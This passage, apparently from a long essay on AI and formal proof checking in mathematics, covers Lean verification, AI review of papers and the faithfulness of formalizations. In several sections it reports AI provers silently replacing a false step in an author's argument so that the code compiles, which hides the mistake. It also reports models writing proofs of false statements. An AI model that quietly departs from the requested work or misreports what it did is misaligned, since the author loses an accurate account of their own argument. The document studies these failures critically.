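A step can also be true and still leave out too much. Lean is not much help here by default, because a strong prover fills in the missing argument and the step passes. Mehta, Lu and colleagues, in *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning*, presented a way to detect such jumps at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Their system, LeanTutor, processes a student's written proof as follows:

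1. A language model splits the proof into declarations, such as "let *M* be the largest absolute value among the entries of *x*", and assertions, such as "*M* = |*x*ⱼ| for some *j*".
2. It turns each assertion into a separate Lean lemma with `sorry` as its proof.
3. A prover tries to prove each lemma.
4. An assembler combines the lemmas and tests whether they prove the theorem.

A false assertion leaves a lemma that the prover cannot prove. To find jumps, the system compares the Lean proof of each lemma it can prove with the items on the course's grading rubric. If the proof of a single assertion covers two or more items, the system flags a jump.

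Suppose the student has to show that *M* is at most *S*, the sum of the absolute values of all the entries. The rubric might give one point for noting that *M* is one of the terms of the sum, and another for noting that a sum of non-negative numbers is at least as large as any of its terms. If a student writes only "clearly *M* ≤ *S*", Lean can prove the statement, but the proof needs both facts, so the detector would flag the step.

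Mehta and colleagues tested the detector on 50 student solutions to one problem, each graded by people on a seven-item rubric. Without the detector, the system agreed with the human graders 57.1% of the time. When it withheld credit for flagged jumps, agreement rose to 62.1%, because it awarded fewer points that the graders had not. The gain is modest, and the system still disagreed with the graders on more than a third of the scores.

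Some of the disagreement may come from the translation. In a separate test on 100 proofs, a language model judged that only about 72% of the students' steps had a matching lemma in Lean. If a step has no matching lemma, the system may fail to credit a correct argument or miss a false one.

The method also needs a rubric for how much a single step may contain. An instructor can write one for a homework problem, but a research paper has no such rubric, and how much its author can leave out depends on who will read it.

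## Can an AI find the flaw by reading, without a formal proof?

Language models can read a proof written in prose and look for steps that leave out too much. Some mathematicians now give a model a paper and ask it to look for mistakes, without writing any Lean code. No kernel checks the model's answer, so it can miss an error or report one that isn't there. The answer can still be useful, because an objection is often much easier to check than the proof.

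### What a useful objection looks like

A model that reads the faulty proof about equal squares might flag the claim that *a* + *b* is not zero and give the counterexample *a* = 1, *b* = −1, which the author can check in seconds. It might also suggest a repair for the author to test, such as requiring both numbers to be positive.

An objection without such evidence is much less useful. If the model writes only that the step "seems unjustified", the author still has to work out whether the step is false, or true but badly explained. Someone also has to check whether the theorem is true, since a theorem can be true even if its proof contains a bad step. Here, 1 and −1 are a counterexample to both the step and the theorem.

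### Five flags in a few dozen papers

Over several months in 2026, Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It flagged a mistake in five of them. He reports in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026) that he checked each one himself and all five were real. In some cases, a counterexample showed that a theorem was false as stated.

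His worked example is a 2023 paper he wrote with his former doctoral student Ramón Ruiz-Medina. It is about maps from a set to itself that respect the way a group *G* moves the set's elements around, called *G*-equivariant maps. The question is how many maps one has to add to the invertible ones to generate all the others. The kernel of a map (unrelated to Lean's kernel) records which elements the map sends to the same place.

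Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in the last section was right, and asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to check the paper. According to its response, the proof of Theorem 17 describes the kernels of some of these maps incorrectly, but the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description.

An invented example shows how a theorem can survive such a mistake. Take the numbers 1 to 4 and a group whose only non-identity element swaps 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. One equivariant map leaves 1 and 2 alone and sends 3 to 1 and 4 to 2, so its kernel pairs 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. Another also leaves 1 and 2 alone but sends 3 to 2 and 4 to 1, so its kernel pairs 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. An author who overlooked the second kernel would have made a mistake, but the number of maps that must be added to the invertible ones would still be one. Swapping 3 and 4 and then applying the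 first map gives the second map, and the swap is invertible, so it was available from the start.

Ruiz-Medina had pointed out the problem with Theorem 17 a few months earlier, so the AI told the authors nothing new, though it found the mistake on its own. Because the papers checked included one with a known mistake, "five in a few dozen" is not an estimate of how often published papers are wrong.

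All five of the AI's flags were real, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if a third of its flags were false alarms in the long run, five in a row would be real about 13% of the time.

The experiment shows even less about how many errors the AI missed. Suppose Castillo-Ramirez checked 36 papers. He would have seen the same five flags whether those were the only faulty papers or the AI had missed 15 others. He stresses that a paper without a flag may still be wrong.

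In the comments below the post, Michael Rozynski argued that models may miss errors because they learn from a literature that contains mistakes. Daniel Tan replied that later stages of training correct many of these mistakes using automated checkers or human verifiers. Rozynski's worry seems most serious for errors that appear in more than one source. A model that had read both books on the odd order theorem might overlook the misprint they share because it had seen it twice, whereas the prover that worked from the misprint in Lean got stuck.

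### Tests with known errors and false statements

Measuring how many errors an AI misses requires papers whose mistakes are already known. In 2025, Guijin Son and colleagues built a test called SPOT from 83 published papers in several fields, with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it reported matched known errors. Few authors would keep reading reports with so few confirmed errors, though some of the other problems may have been real errors that nobody had recorded.

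These numbers are about a year and a half old, and far stronger models have come out since. Castillo-Ramirez's results suggest that false alarms are now much rarer, at least when the user knows the field.

The other recent evidence also points to improvement, but it comes from very small tests. The AI reviewer in *PaperFormalizer* found all five faulty results in one paper by reading alone, and later work in Lean found no others. In the MathCoPilot test, two models each rejected both of the deliberately wrong proofs, but the test included no sound ones.

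Models can also make the opposite mistake: when asked to prove a false statement, a model may write a proof. Asked to show that integers with equal squares are equal, it might write the very words "since *a* + *b* is not zero". Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev measured this in 2025 with BrokenMath, a benchmark of competition problems altered so that the statement to be proved is false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Changing how the models were used and training them further reduced the problem but did not remove it.

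GPT-5 is also out of date, and the rate for current models may be much lower. It is still better to ask a model for the weakest step or a counterexample than to ask it to confirm that a proof is correct, which invites agreement. A prover working in Lean may be just as likely to accept a false statement, but it cannot finish a proof of that statement.

### The sign error in OpenAI's release

OpenAI published its 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three less than 24 hours later. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. One of the withdrawn manuscripts is about a special case of the Hodge conjecture.

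It is unclear whether a reader, a model or one of OpenAI's own checks found the sign error, so the case is not evidence for AI review in particular. None of the three papers had Lean code. A formalization would probably have exposed the error, because a wrong sign usually leaves an equation that nobody can prove.

The case does show a limit of reading papers one at a time. A human or AI reviewer who read only one of the two dependent papers might have checked every line of its own argument without finding the fault. Once somebody finds an error, they also have to trace which other papers rely on the same material.

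OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界, in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). The revisions included repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying assumptions and updating one outdated citation. A spokesperson said the company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws papers that it cannot fix. The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or just over 2%. That figure covers only problems noticed in the first few days, so it is not an error rate.

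The quality of the writing also affects how many errors people notice. In a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026), the mathematician Sophie Huiberts calls OpenAI's proofs "fiendishly hard to parse" and argues that anyone who publishes a theorem has a duty to explain it. An AI reviewer may read such a paper faster than a person, but whoever checks its objections still has to understand the passages they refer to.

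### The 940-page draft

A few hours after Levent Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a second proposed proof appeared. Its author, Alessandro Masullo, had worked for about 12 years on the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the original conjecture to a large family of similar functions. His proposed proof covers more of these functions than Alpöge's theorem does. Ravi Vakil, a Stanford mathematician and president of the American Mathematical Society, posted the 940-page draft in *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026) and described it as "all human, with no AI".

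The original plan was for Masullo to spend a year at Stanford polishing the text, and to announce it once enough other people had read it. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been studying it for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". Vakil asked people to check the draft quickly, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of different AI models. The Chinese news service 财联社, in *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), cites a summary by the mathematician John Baez. According to the summary, a key calculation may be wrong, an inference does not hold, and the part meant to reach the final conclusion contains only placeholders.

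Nobody needed an AI to see the placeholders. The technology outlet APPSO, in *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), lists many of them:

- On page 514, under a heading about putting the pieces of the argument together, there is only a footnote reading "Include section."
- Chapter 13, which should derive the generalized Riemann hypothesis, is two pages long. Its first theorem consists of the words "Let *F* be a number field" and a note about the correct statement.
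- Chapter 14 cites a bound from a theorem that the draft never states.

It is harder to tell whether these gaps are small. Masullo's argument starts from a formula that relates the primes to the zeros of the zeta function. In 1998 Alain Connes obtained a version for finitely many primes at a time, and Masullo wants to extend it to all primes at once. He then measures functions coarsely, so that only zeros inside a narrow strip around the critical line contribute. Shrinking the strip would rule out zeros off the line.

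A reader on the forum LessWrong ran an AI tool over the whole draft. The reader reported that the first six chapters were largely written out and that the formulas for individual primes looked like a real contribution, but that the step to all primes was missing. That step alone is almost equivalent to the generalized Riemann hypothesis, by a classical formula of André Weil, so if the report is right, the draft lacks its most difficult part.

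This objection is potentially much more important than a wrong constant, but it is harder to test because there is no number to plug in, as there was with 1 and −1. An expert has to judge whether the missing step is as difficult as the reader claims and whether the earlier chapters supply a way to prove it.

The reports have not settled the matter. Il Post's *C'è un altro matematico che potrebbe aver dimostrato l'ipotesi di Riemann* (2026) reports that Vakil thanked the people who sent them and wrote that all of the community's doubts must be resolved before it can accept the proof. Masullo said he had known about many errors, that the text was not ready to submit or circulate, and that he had planned to spend about a year revising it. He also maintained that the mathematics was complete and only the writing remained. On 25 November, 财联社 reported that Conrad described the manuscript as undergoing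 major revision.

So AI helped readers find problems within hours in a text that Conrad, a leading expert, had studied for months. The speed is impressive, but the comparison is not quite fair to Conrad. He had already given Masullo extensive feedback, which Masullo was still working into the draft, and Conrad may have known about the same gaps. Faults are also easy to find in an unfinished draft. The accounts do not show how many of the reported problems were real, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

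Alpöge's proof also attracted doubts. APPSO reports that some people wondered whether its error terms were too good to be true, and whether the accumulated error might ruin the argument at the critical scale. The Lean check settled those doubts without anyone having to explain the estimates. Masullo's draft has no comparable check, so each objection needs its own answer.

### How reading compares with formal checking

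| | AI reads the written proof | Formal checking in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little for the first reading, then a few minutes to check a concrete objection | Days or weeks for a paper, more if Mathlib lacks the theory |
| False alarms | The model may misread a correct step | A correct step may fail because the prover is weak or the translation is wrong |
| Missed errors | An unknown number | None in the accepted formal proof, if its statement and definitions are right |
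| What the author gets | An objection to a particular step, ideally with a counterexample or a repair | A proof that the formal theorem holds, or a gap that remains open |

Castillo-Ramirez likes this approach mainly because a flagged error is quick to check. If someone tells him that a lemma fails for *n* = 2 and shows why, he can verify it in minutes, while certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks. He values formalization when every step needs checking, but thinks most papers don't need a certificate.

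Formalizing a paper takes more work than having an AI read it, but the difference is shrinking now that agents like Armstrong's can formalize a long paper in a day or two. A person still has to check the Lean statements afterwards.

Formal checking is not clearly better than AI review at avoiding false alarms. LeanSide also rejected some correct steps, and a failed proof attempt leaves the author with an open goal and no explanation, whereas a good AI review points to something more specific. But Lean is decisively better at avoiding missed errors, because a proof it accepts has no gaps, while an AI review may find nothing only because the reviewer is weak.

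The two methods work well in sequence. An AI can read the paper first and find the easy-to-spot mistakes, so that nobody spends days trying to formalize a false lemma. The system in *PaperFormalizer* works in this order. Lean can also confirm the reviewer's counterexample, as it did for 1 and −1.

Castillo-Ramirez would like journals to offer an AI check when authors submit a paper and to have referees examine any concrete objections. David Craven had argued that authors should run such a check themselves before submitting. For papers already in print, Castillo-Ramirez proposes a public record linked to each paper, where anyone could see which mistakes people have reported, confirmed and fixed. Journals rarely publish corrections, and specialists know of many errors that no one has written up. Without a record, later readers have to find the same mistake again, as ChatGPT did with Theorem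 17 a few months after Ruiz-Medina.

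## Can a valid formal proof hide a faulty written argument?

A formal proof that Lean accepts has no gaps, but the written proof it came from may still be wrong. An AI prover that reaches a false step can replace it with a correct one. In several projects, people found such steps because the prover got stuck or they read its logs. If the prover finishes without help, the author may never learn of the mistake.

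A valid formal proof can hide a faulty written argument unless it is faithful, meaning that it follows the same argument as the written proof. A formal proof can be unfaithful even if its statement matches the written theorem exactly.

### A wrong factorization and a correct Lean proof

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*. The theorem is that *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. According to the written proof, −1 is a double root and 1 a single root, so *p*(*x*) = (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². The product is supposedly at least 0 because both factors are.

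The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong in two places. The factorization is false, because at *x* = 0, *p* equals 1 and the product equals −1. The factor *x* − 1 is also negative whenever *x* is below 1. The roots are right, but their multiplicities are swapped. The correct factorization is (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), where the square is never negative and *x* + 1 is at least 0 for the values in question.

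Bastounis and colleagues gave the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and asked it to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles. It returned a correct proof with the correct multiplicities. Such a proof could look like this:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1)^2 * (x + 1) := by
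    ring
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg (sq_nonneg (x - 1)) (by linarith)
```

A faithful translation would have started from this skeleton instead:

```lean
theorem cubic_nonneg (x : ℝ) (hx : -1 ≤ x) :
    0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 := by
  have factor : x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
    sorry
  have nonneg : 0 ≤ x - 1 := by
    sorry
  rw [factor]
  exact mul_nonneg nonneg (sq_nonneg (x + 1))
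```

Nobody can fill either `sorry`, so an author who received this version would find both mistakes. The first version hides them because it has the same statement, which doesn't mention any factors, and the kernel checks the proof only against that statement. The author asked for their own argument in Lean, got code that compiles, and will naturally conclude that the argument was right. They might notice that the square has moved in a proof this short, but they probably wouldn't in a project of many thousands of lines.

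Bastounis and colleagues trace the problem to how such systems work. The AI receives a Lean statement and a written proof, writes an attempt guided by the written proof, runs Lean, and revises until Lean accepts the result. No step compares the result with the written argument. If that argument is wrong, Lean will never accept a faithful translation of it, so the AI can succeed only by departing from the argument.

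The AI may also replace a correct argument. The second example is about a symmetric matrix *A*, a square table of numbers that stays the same when its rows and columns trade places. The theorem is that the trace of *A*², the sum of its diagonal entries, is never negative. The written proof changes to a basis in which *A* has its eigenvalues on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the trace is the sum of the squared eigenvalues. ChatGPT's Lean proof instead used symmetry to show that the trace is the sum of the squares of all the entries of *A*.

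The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and −1, whose squares sum to 9 + 1 = 10. The squares of its entries also sum to 10, since 1 + 4 + 4 + 1 = 10. Both arguments are correct and the second is simpler, so someone who only wants the theorem loses nothing. But Lean never checked the argument about eigenvalues, so a mistake in it would have gone unnoticed.

### What differs in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof?

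Bastounis and colleagues found similar changes in a research result. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had found a blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, as Quanta Magazine reported. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* constructs a fluid that an outside force sets moving from rest and that reaches unbounded velocity in finite time, although its kinetic energy stays bounded. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, formalizing and verifying the argument took another 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra.

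Quanta wrote that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. The check is a reasonable basis for confidence in the theorem, but not in the written argument for it. OpenAI describes the code as formalizations of the "results" in its papers, which doesn't mean that the code follows the written proofs.

The first mismatch concerns an equation on a torus, which one can picture as a square with opposite edges joined. The solution is a function φ whose rate of change in one fixed direction is a given function *F*. The paper bounds the derivatives of φ up to order *m* using derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem requires derivatives of *F* up to order *m* + 5.

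Both arguments split *F* into waves, one for each pair of whole numbers *k*, and add up their contributions:

1. Solving for φ can enlarge the wave for *k* by a factor of about |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges it by up to |*k*|ᵐ.
2. Each derivative of *F* that one can control gains back a factor of |*k*|.
3. With *m* + 4 derivatives, what remains is about 1/|*k*|³. In two dimensions the sum over all *k* is finite for any power above 2, so this is enough.
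4. The Lean proof applies a general lemma that uses four derivatives on top of the *m* + 1 from the first step. That makes *m* + 5, and leaves 1/|*k*|⁴.

The Lean estimate is weaker because it requires more. By this count, the paper's stronger estimate also appears to be correct, but Lean has not checked it. Anyone who cites it elsewhere can rely only on the written argument.

The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions with the same data must be equal. The argument bounds a term that involves the difference of their pressures, in a region whose size is set by a number *R* ≥ 1:

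- **Paper:** (*C*/*R*) · [(*B* + 1)*B*^(1/2) + *R*^(−3/4) *B*^(3/4)]
- **Lean:** *C* · [(*B*^(1/2) + 1)(*A*/*R* + 1/*R*²) + *R*^(−7/4) *B*^(3/4)]

*B* measures how large the difference between the two velocities is in that region, *A* measures how steeply it varies, and *C* does not depend on *R*. The last term is the same in both bounds, but the Lean bound involves *A* and the paper's does not. The paper bounds *B* in terms of *A*, but removing *A* from the Lean bound would require bounding *A* in terms of *B*. Bastounis and colleagues therefore consider the two bounds hard to compare.

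The difference comes from the method. The paper cites a known theorem about the operators that recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses only a special case, which follows easily from Fourier analysis and was presumably easier to prove from scratch. This special case requires an extra derivative, which is where *A* comes from. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's bound holds only at almost every time.

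Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they explicitly make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct. They call these changes "mistranslations", but a person formalizing the paper might well have made the same choices. The examples still show that the Lean code does not check every lemma in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find more mismatches in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, but have only examined it briefly.

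When they asked GPT-6 Astra Ultra about each of the two passages, it described the mismatch in just over three minutes. In each question they named the passage and said they were worried about it, which could have encouraged the model to agree, so they also compared the paper and the code by hand. Finding such differences seems to take little time if somebody thinks to ask about them.

### How often do AI translators correct mistakes silently?

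Two passages from one paper can't show how common silent corrections are. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured how often they occur by planting errors. They took 12,784 single steps from solutions that people had marked as correct and had a language model change each one slightly to make it false. Eight AI systems then translated both versions into Lean statements, and a prover tried to prove or refute each translation. If the translation of a false step can be proved, the system that translated it has corrected the mistake.

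One such step started from 3ˣ = 5 and contained the number 51 where the original had 45. The translator Kimina correctly declared *x* a real number in the original, but declared it a natural number in the false version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so anything could be proved from that assumption, including the wrong number.

All four models trained specifically for translation often corrected errors in this way. One of them, Goedel, was the best at translating correct steps and made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training models to produce correct Lean proofs. Four general models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, silently corrected errors much less often.

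Most of the planted errors were real. AI judges considered 97.8% of the altered steps false, and people who checked a sample agreed with one of the judges 95.9% of the time. But the test only detects translations that turn a false step into a true statement or a true step into a false one, so a system could get a perfect score by translating every true step as 0 = 0 and every false one as 0 = 1.

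The general models' better results may not carry over to whole proofs, because this test only required them to state each step. ChatGPT had to deliver a finished proof of the cubic theorem, which it could not have done with the wrong factorization.

### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI can translate faithfully in every case. They call the task "harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs.

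The argument begins with an imaginary textbook with a trivial claim about a number *r*, namely that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The book defines *r* as 1/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the smallest natural number for which a certain equation has no solution in natural numbers. If the equation has a solution for every *n*, there is no smallest such number, and *r* does not exist.

Suppose the equation is *x* + *y* = *n*. It has the solution *x* = *n*, *y* = 0 for every *n*, so *r* does not exist and a faithful translator should refuse to translate the claim. However, Lean's function for finding the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gives *n* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean accepts the claim.

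This case is easy to work out, but the book has an infinite list of equations, each with at least nine unknowns besides *n*. No program can decide for every such equation whether it has a solution, and this problem is already as hard as the halting problem. The translator has to decide whether there is any *n* for which the equation has no solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that this would be impossible in general even for a machine that could solve the halting problem. By adding more layers of "for every" and "there is" to the definition, they reach every finite level of a standard scale of difficulty, and their slogan refers to this result.

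The result assumes a translator that responds to every item on the list with either a faithful translation or a refusal. In practice a translator can also leave open whether such an *n* exists. It can state the existence claim as a separate lemma with a `sorry` in place of a proof, which makes the gap visible. Real papers usually give a reason why the objects they define exist, and then the translator only has to translate that reason.

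Similarly, no program can decide every mathematical statement, yet AI provers have formalized Fermat's Last Theorem. So the result is a good reason not to expect a perfect translator, but it is little guide to how well one can do on ordinary papers. It also doesn't explain the changes in the Navier–Stokes code, which are to be expected from any process that accepts whatever compiles. As of early December, nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper.

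### Tying the formal proof to the written one

One remedy is to translate the intermediate steps of the written proof first and then lock them. If the intermediate steps of the cubic proof had been locked, an AI prover could not have moved the square from one factor to the other. *LeanFlow* (Milikić, Guilloud and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system. An AI reviewer compares each draft statement with the passage it came from and sends it back until the two match. The system then locks the statements before the prover starts work.

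*AIProver* adds a check of the argument itself. It can run inside a coding agent such as Claude Code, which plans and judges while AIProver's own model writes the Lean code. This division makes sense because the model is bad at judging its own statements. An earlier version, given one attempt at each of 509 training problems, solved 205 but produced complete code for the wrong theorem on another 173. The developers tried and failed to teach the model to notice this mistake.

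The instructions for the coding agent work as follows:

1. List the definitions, the parts of the theorem and the intermediate lemmas of the written proof. Settle ambiguities, such as whether counting starts at 0 or 1.
2. Ask AIProver for four attempts at the whole problem, and accept the first that passes the checks in steps 4 and 5.
3. If none passes, freeze a skeleton with every lemma of the written proof. Give these lemmas to the job that proves the main theorem, so that it has less reason to invent another route.
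4. Back-translate the theorem into plain English without looking at the original, and only then compare the two, clause by clause.
5. Check that each written lemma has a matching Lean lemma and that the main proof uses it in the same place. A proof by induction should remain one, though automatic tactics may finish steps that the author also treated as routine.

The order in step 4 matters because someone who has just reread the original tends to read its meaning into the code. For the final check, the agent can give the Lean file to a helper that has never seen the original.

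For the cubic, back-translating the proof would have produced the sentence "*p*(*x*) equals (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1)", which an author could compare with their own line in seconds. Back-translating only the theorem would not have helped, because its statement was correct. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody still has to confirm that the English matches the code and that its reasoning matches the original. They are right that back-translation cannot guarantee a faithful proof, but it makes the comparison much easier for an author who doesn't read Lean.

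An AI that does the comparing can also be wrong. In Meta's project to formalize 26 textbooks, other AIs did most of the checking. Meta reported that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized. Jack McCarthy, a Lean user quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, looked at that book and could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error.

AIProver's developers tested it on 771 theorems with written proofs, giving it four attempts at each. The last column gives the share of theorems for which at least one attempt had both a correct statement and a complete proof.

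| Set-up | Code compiles | Correct statement, complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| AIProver alone | 94.8% | 36.7% |
| Codex alone | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Codex with AIProver | 98.7% | 62.4% |
| Claude Code alone | 92.2% | 41.9% |
| Claude Code with Numina-Lean-Agent | 100% | 72.5% |
| Claude Code with AIProver | 100% | 79.8% |

Two AI models judged the statements by comparing the code with the original in two ways, one of which was back-translation. A statement counted as correct only if all four verdicts were favourable. AIProver roughly doubled the scores of both coding agents. Its lead over Numina-Lean-Agent in Claude Code came almost entirely from algebra and number theory. In logic and foundations, which supplied 471 of the theorems, the two scored almost the same, at 70.7% and 70.1%.

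These are good results for statements, but *AIProver* does not score whether the formal proof follows the written one, because its developers know of no reliable way to do so. The training reward includes a small penalty if the proof's length differs from that of a reference proof, but this would not catch the error in the cubic example, where the right and wrong versions are about equally long.

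The test problems would also make silent corrections hard to see. Of the 771 theorems, 700 come from the library of Mizar, an older proof assistant. Claude wrote the prose versions from proofs that Mizar had already checked, so few of these versions should contain false steps. The developers also did not test the instructions separately from the specially trained model, so it is unclear how much the frozen skeletons and back-translation contributed.

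### Reporting a failed step before repairing it

Even with a frozen skeleton, someone has to decide what happens when a step is false. AIProver's instructions don't tell the agent to inform the author. When its model works alone and a step doesn't translate directly, the instructions are to "prove that step some other way" without changing the theorem. This protects the theorem, but it also permits the kind of repair that hid the mistake in the cubic proof.

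A better instruction would be to report the failed step first, with evidence, and to repair it afterwards under a different name. For the wrong factorization, the evidence could be a short Lean proof that it fails:

```lean
theorem written_factor_false :
    ¬ ∀ x : ℝ, x^3 - x^2 - x + 1 = (x - 1) * (x + 1)^2 := by
  intro h
  have h0 := h 0
  norm_num at h0
```

The author then gets a checked counterexample at *x* = 0 as well as a correct proof. LeanMarathon's workers already follow a similar rule. If the agent finds no counterexample, it should say that it replaced the step without knowing whether the original was false. Changes like the ones in the trace proof and the Navier–Stokes code need only a note that the formal proof uses a different argument.

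An instruction may not be enough, because a model can fail to follow it and the kernel won't detect this. Cornish and colleagues suggest also training translators on false inputs, so that they learn to preserve errors. Their method of planting errors could also test whether the instruction works. Researchers would insert a known mistake into a correct written proof, ask for a formalization, and count how often the agent reports the mistake. Neither *FaithformBench* nor *AIProver* includes such a test on whole proofs.

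## Does a checked proof still need a human explanation?

Mathematicians disagree about whether anyone still has to explain a formal proof to readers once it has the right statement, passes every check and follows the written argument faithfully. The Riemann proof is the hardest case, because everyone can rely on the theorem but nobody can yet fully explain it.

### Is a certificate enough to know that a theorem is true?

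Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, believes theorems that Lean has accepted, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), an essay on Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians discuss AI. Friedman would claim to *know* that one of OpenAI's results is true only after studying the proof and being convinced by it.

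The argument starts from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely sure. That rule is too strict for most of life, but Friedman thinks mathematicians can follow it because the things they study are abstract. The mathematician David Bessis gives the example of someone who doubts that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. The doubter tries to picture a third point, fails, and comes away convinced. Experts get their quick intuition from years of testing mental pictures in this way. Friedman considers such doubting essential to mathematics. Lean mechanizes it, but a person who only sees that the check passed has not tested any mental picture of their own.

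One reply is that mathematicians already take most of what they cite on authority, and Lean is an unusually good authority because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. Being convinced is also an unreliable test of truth. Experts trusted Roby's lemma on divided powers for decades although its proof was wrong. Friedman is right that a certificate doesn't provide understanding, but the claim that it doesn't provide knowledge is harder to defend. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, takes the opposite view, arguing that we now know the Riemann hypothesis is true, even without knowing how or why.

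Thomas Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who uses a theorem needs it to be true but rarely needs to know why. On this view, reliability matters most, and formal proof provides it even where human referees give up, as they did with the Kepler conjecture.

Hales's critics point out that hardly anyone doubts most established theorems, so checking them adds little reliability. The case for checking new AI results is much stronger, and checking is worth most for the proofs that people find hardest to read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) call OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof mostly incomprehensible, but say the Lean code leaves little doubt that the result is correct.

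### An answer or a solution?

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think a certified result can still leave a problem unsolved. *After Math* (2026) separates two notions of proof. A *logical* proof is one a machine can check without understanding it. An *intelligible* proof gives people ideas they can grasp, pass on and use. People used to produce both together, because nobody could write an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

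By their standard, OpenAI has answered the Navier–Stokes question, but it is unclear whether anyone has solved it. They cite the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the million-dollar prize for the problem and says that a proof gives "not only certitude, but also understanding". They are equally strict about ideas without proofs. William Thurston's work on three-dimensional spaces contained a major insight, but critics complained in 1993 that its incomplete proofs were holding back other mathematicians.

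De Toffoli and Duede also ask what mathematicians will do if AI learns to write intelligible proofs too. Mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, connect distant fields and teach, and that work continues after somebody else answers a question. De Toffoli and Duede therefore see no need to fall back on the comparison with chess players, who kept playing after computers beat them because playing has value apart from winning.

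Their definition of "solved" has the odd consequence that a problem could go from unsolved to solved years after its proof appeared, only because somebody had written a better explanation. It seems clearer to say that the problem is solved but people do not yet understand the solution. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford objects to recent statements that put human understanding first. Juhász thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries. On this view, people should keep the ability to understand mathematics, but nobody should keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. De Toffoli and Duede don't ask for problems to be kept unsolved, so their position is closer to Juhász's than it sounds.

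Filippo Nuccio, one of Mathlib's maintainers, rejects the idea that formalization and understanding are separate. According to *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), people understand mathematics better by formalizing it, and the code they publish contains that understanding. The argument is convincing when a person chooses the definitions and works out why a step fails, but it doesn't apply to code that AI agents wrote on their own.

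People may still want a better explanation of a theorem after its proof has been formally checked. Students at Caltech planned a "Mathathon" in which teams would attack open problems with AI. After several thousand people signed a letter against it, the organizers and some of their critics agreed to look for new proofs of old results instead. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that one candidate on their list runs to more than 250 pages and fills the whole Fall 1963 issue of the *Pacific Journal of Mathematics*. This is Walter Feit and John Thompson's proof of the odd order theorem, which people formalized long before the current AI provers. Nobody doubts the proof, but people still want one they can follow. The schedule also leaves time for explanation, with 40 hours to work on the problems and then two months for some of the teams to write up their results with mentors.

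### The duty to explain and to give credit

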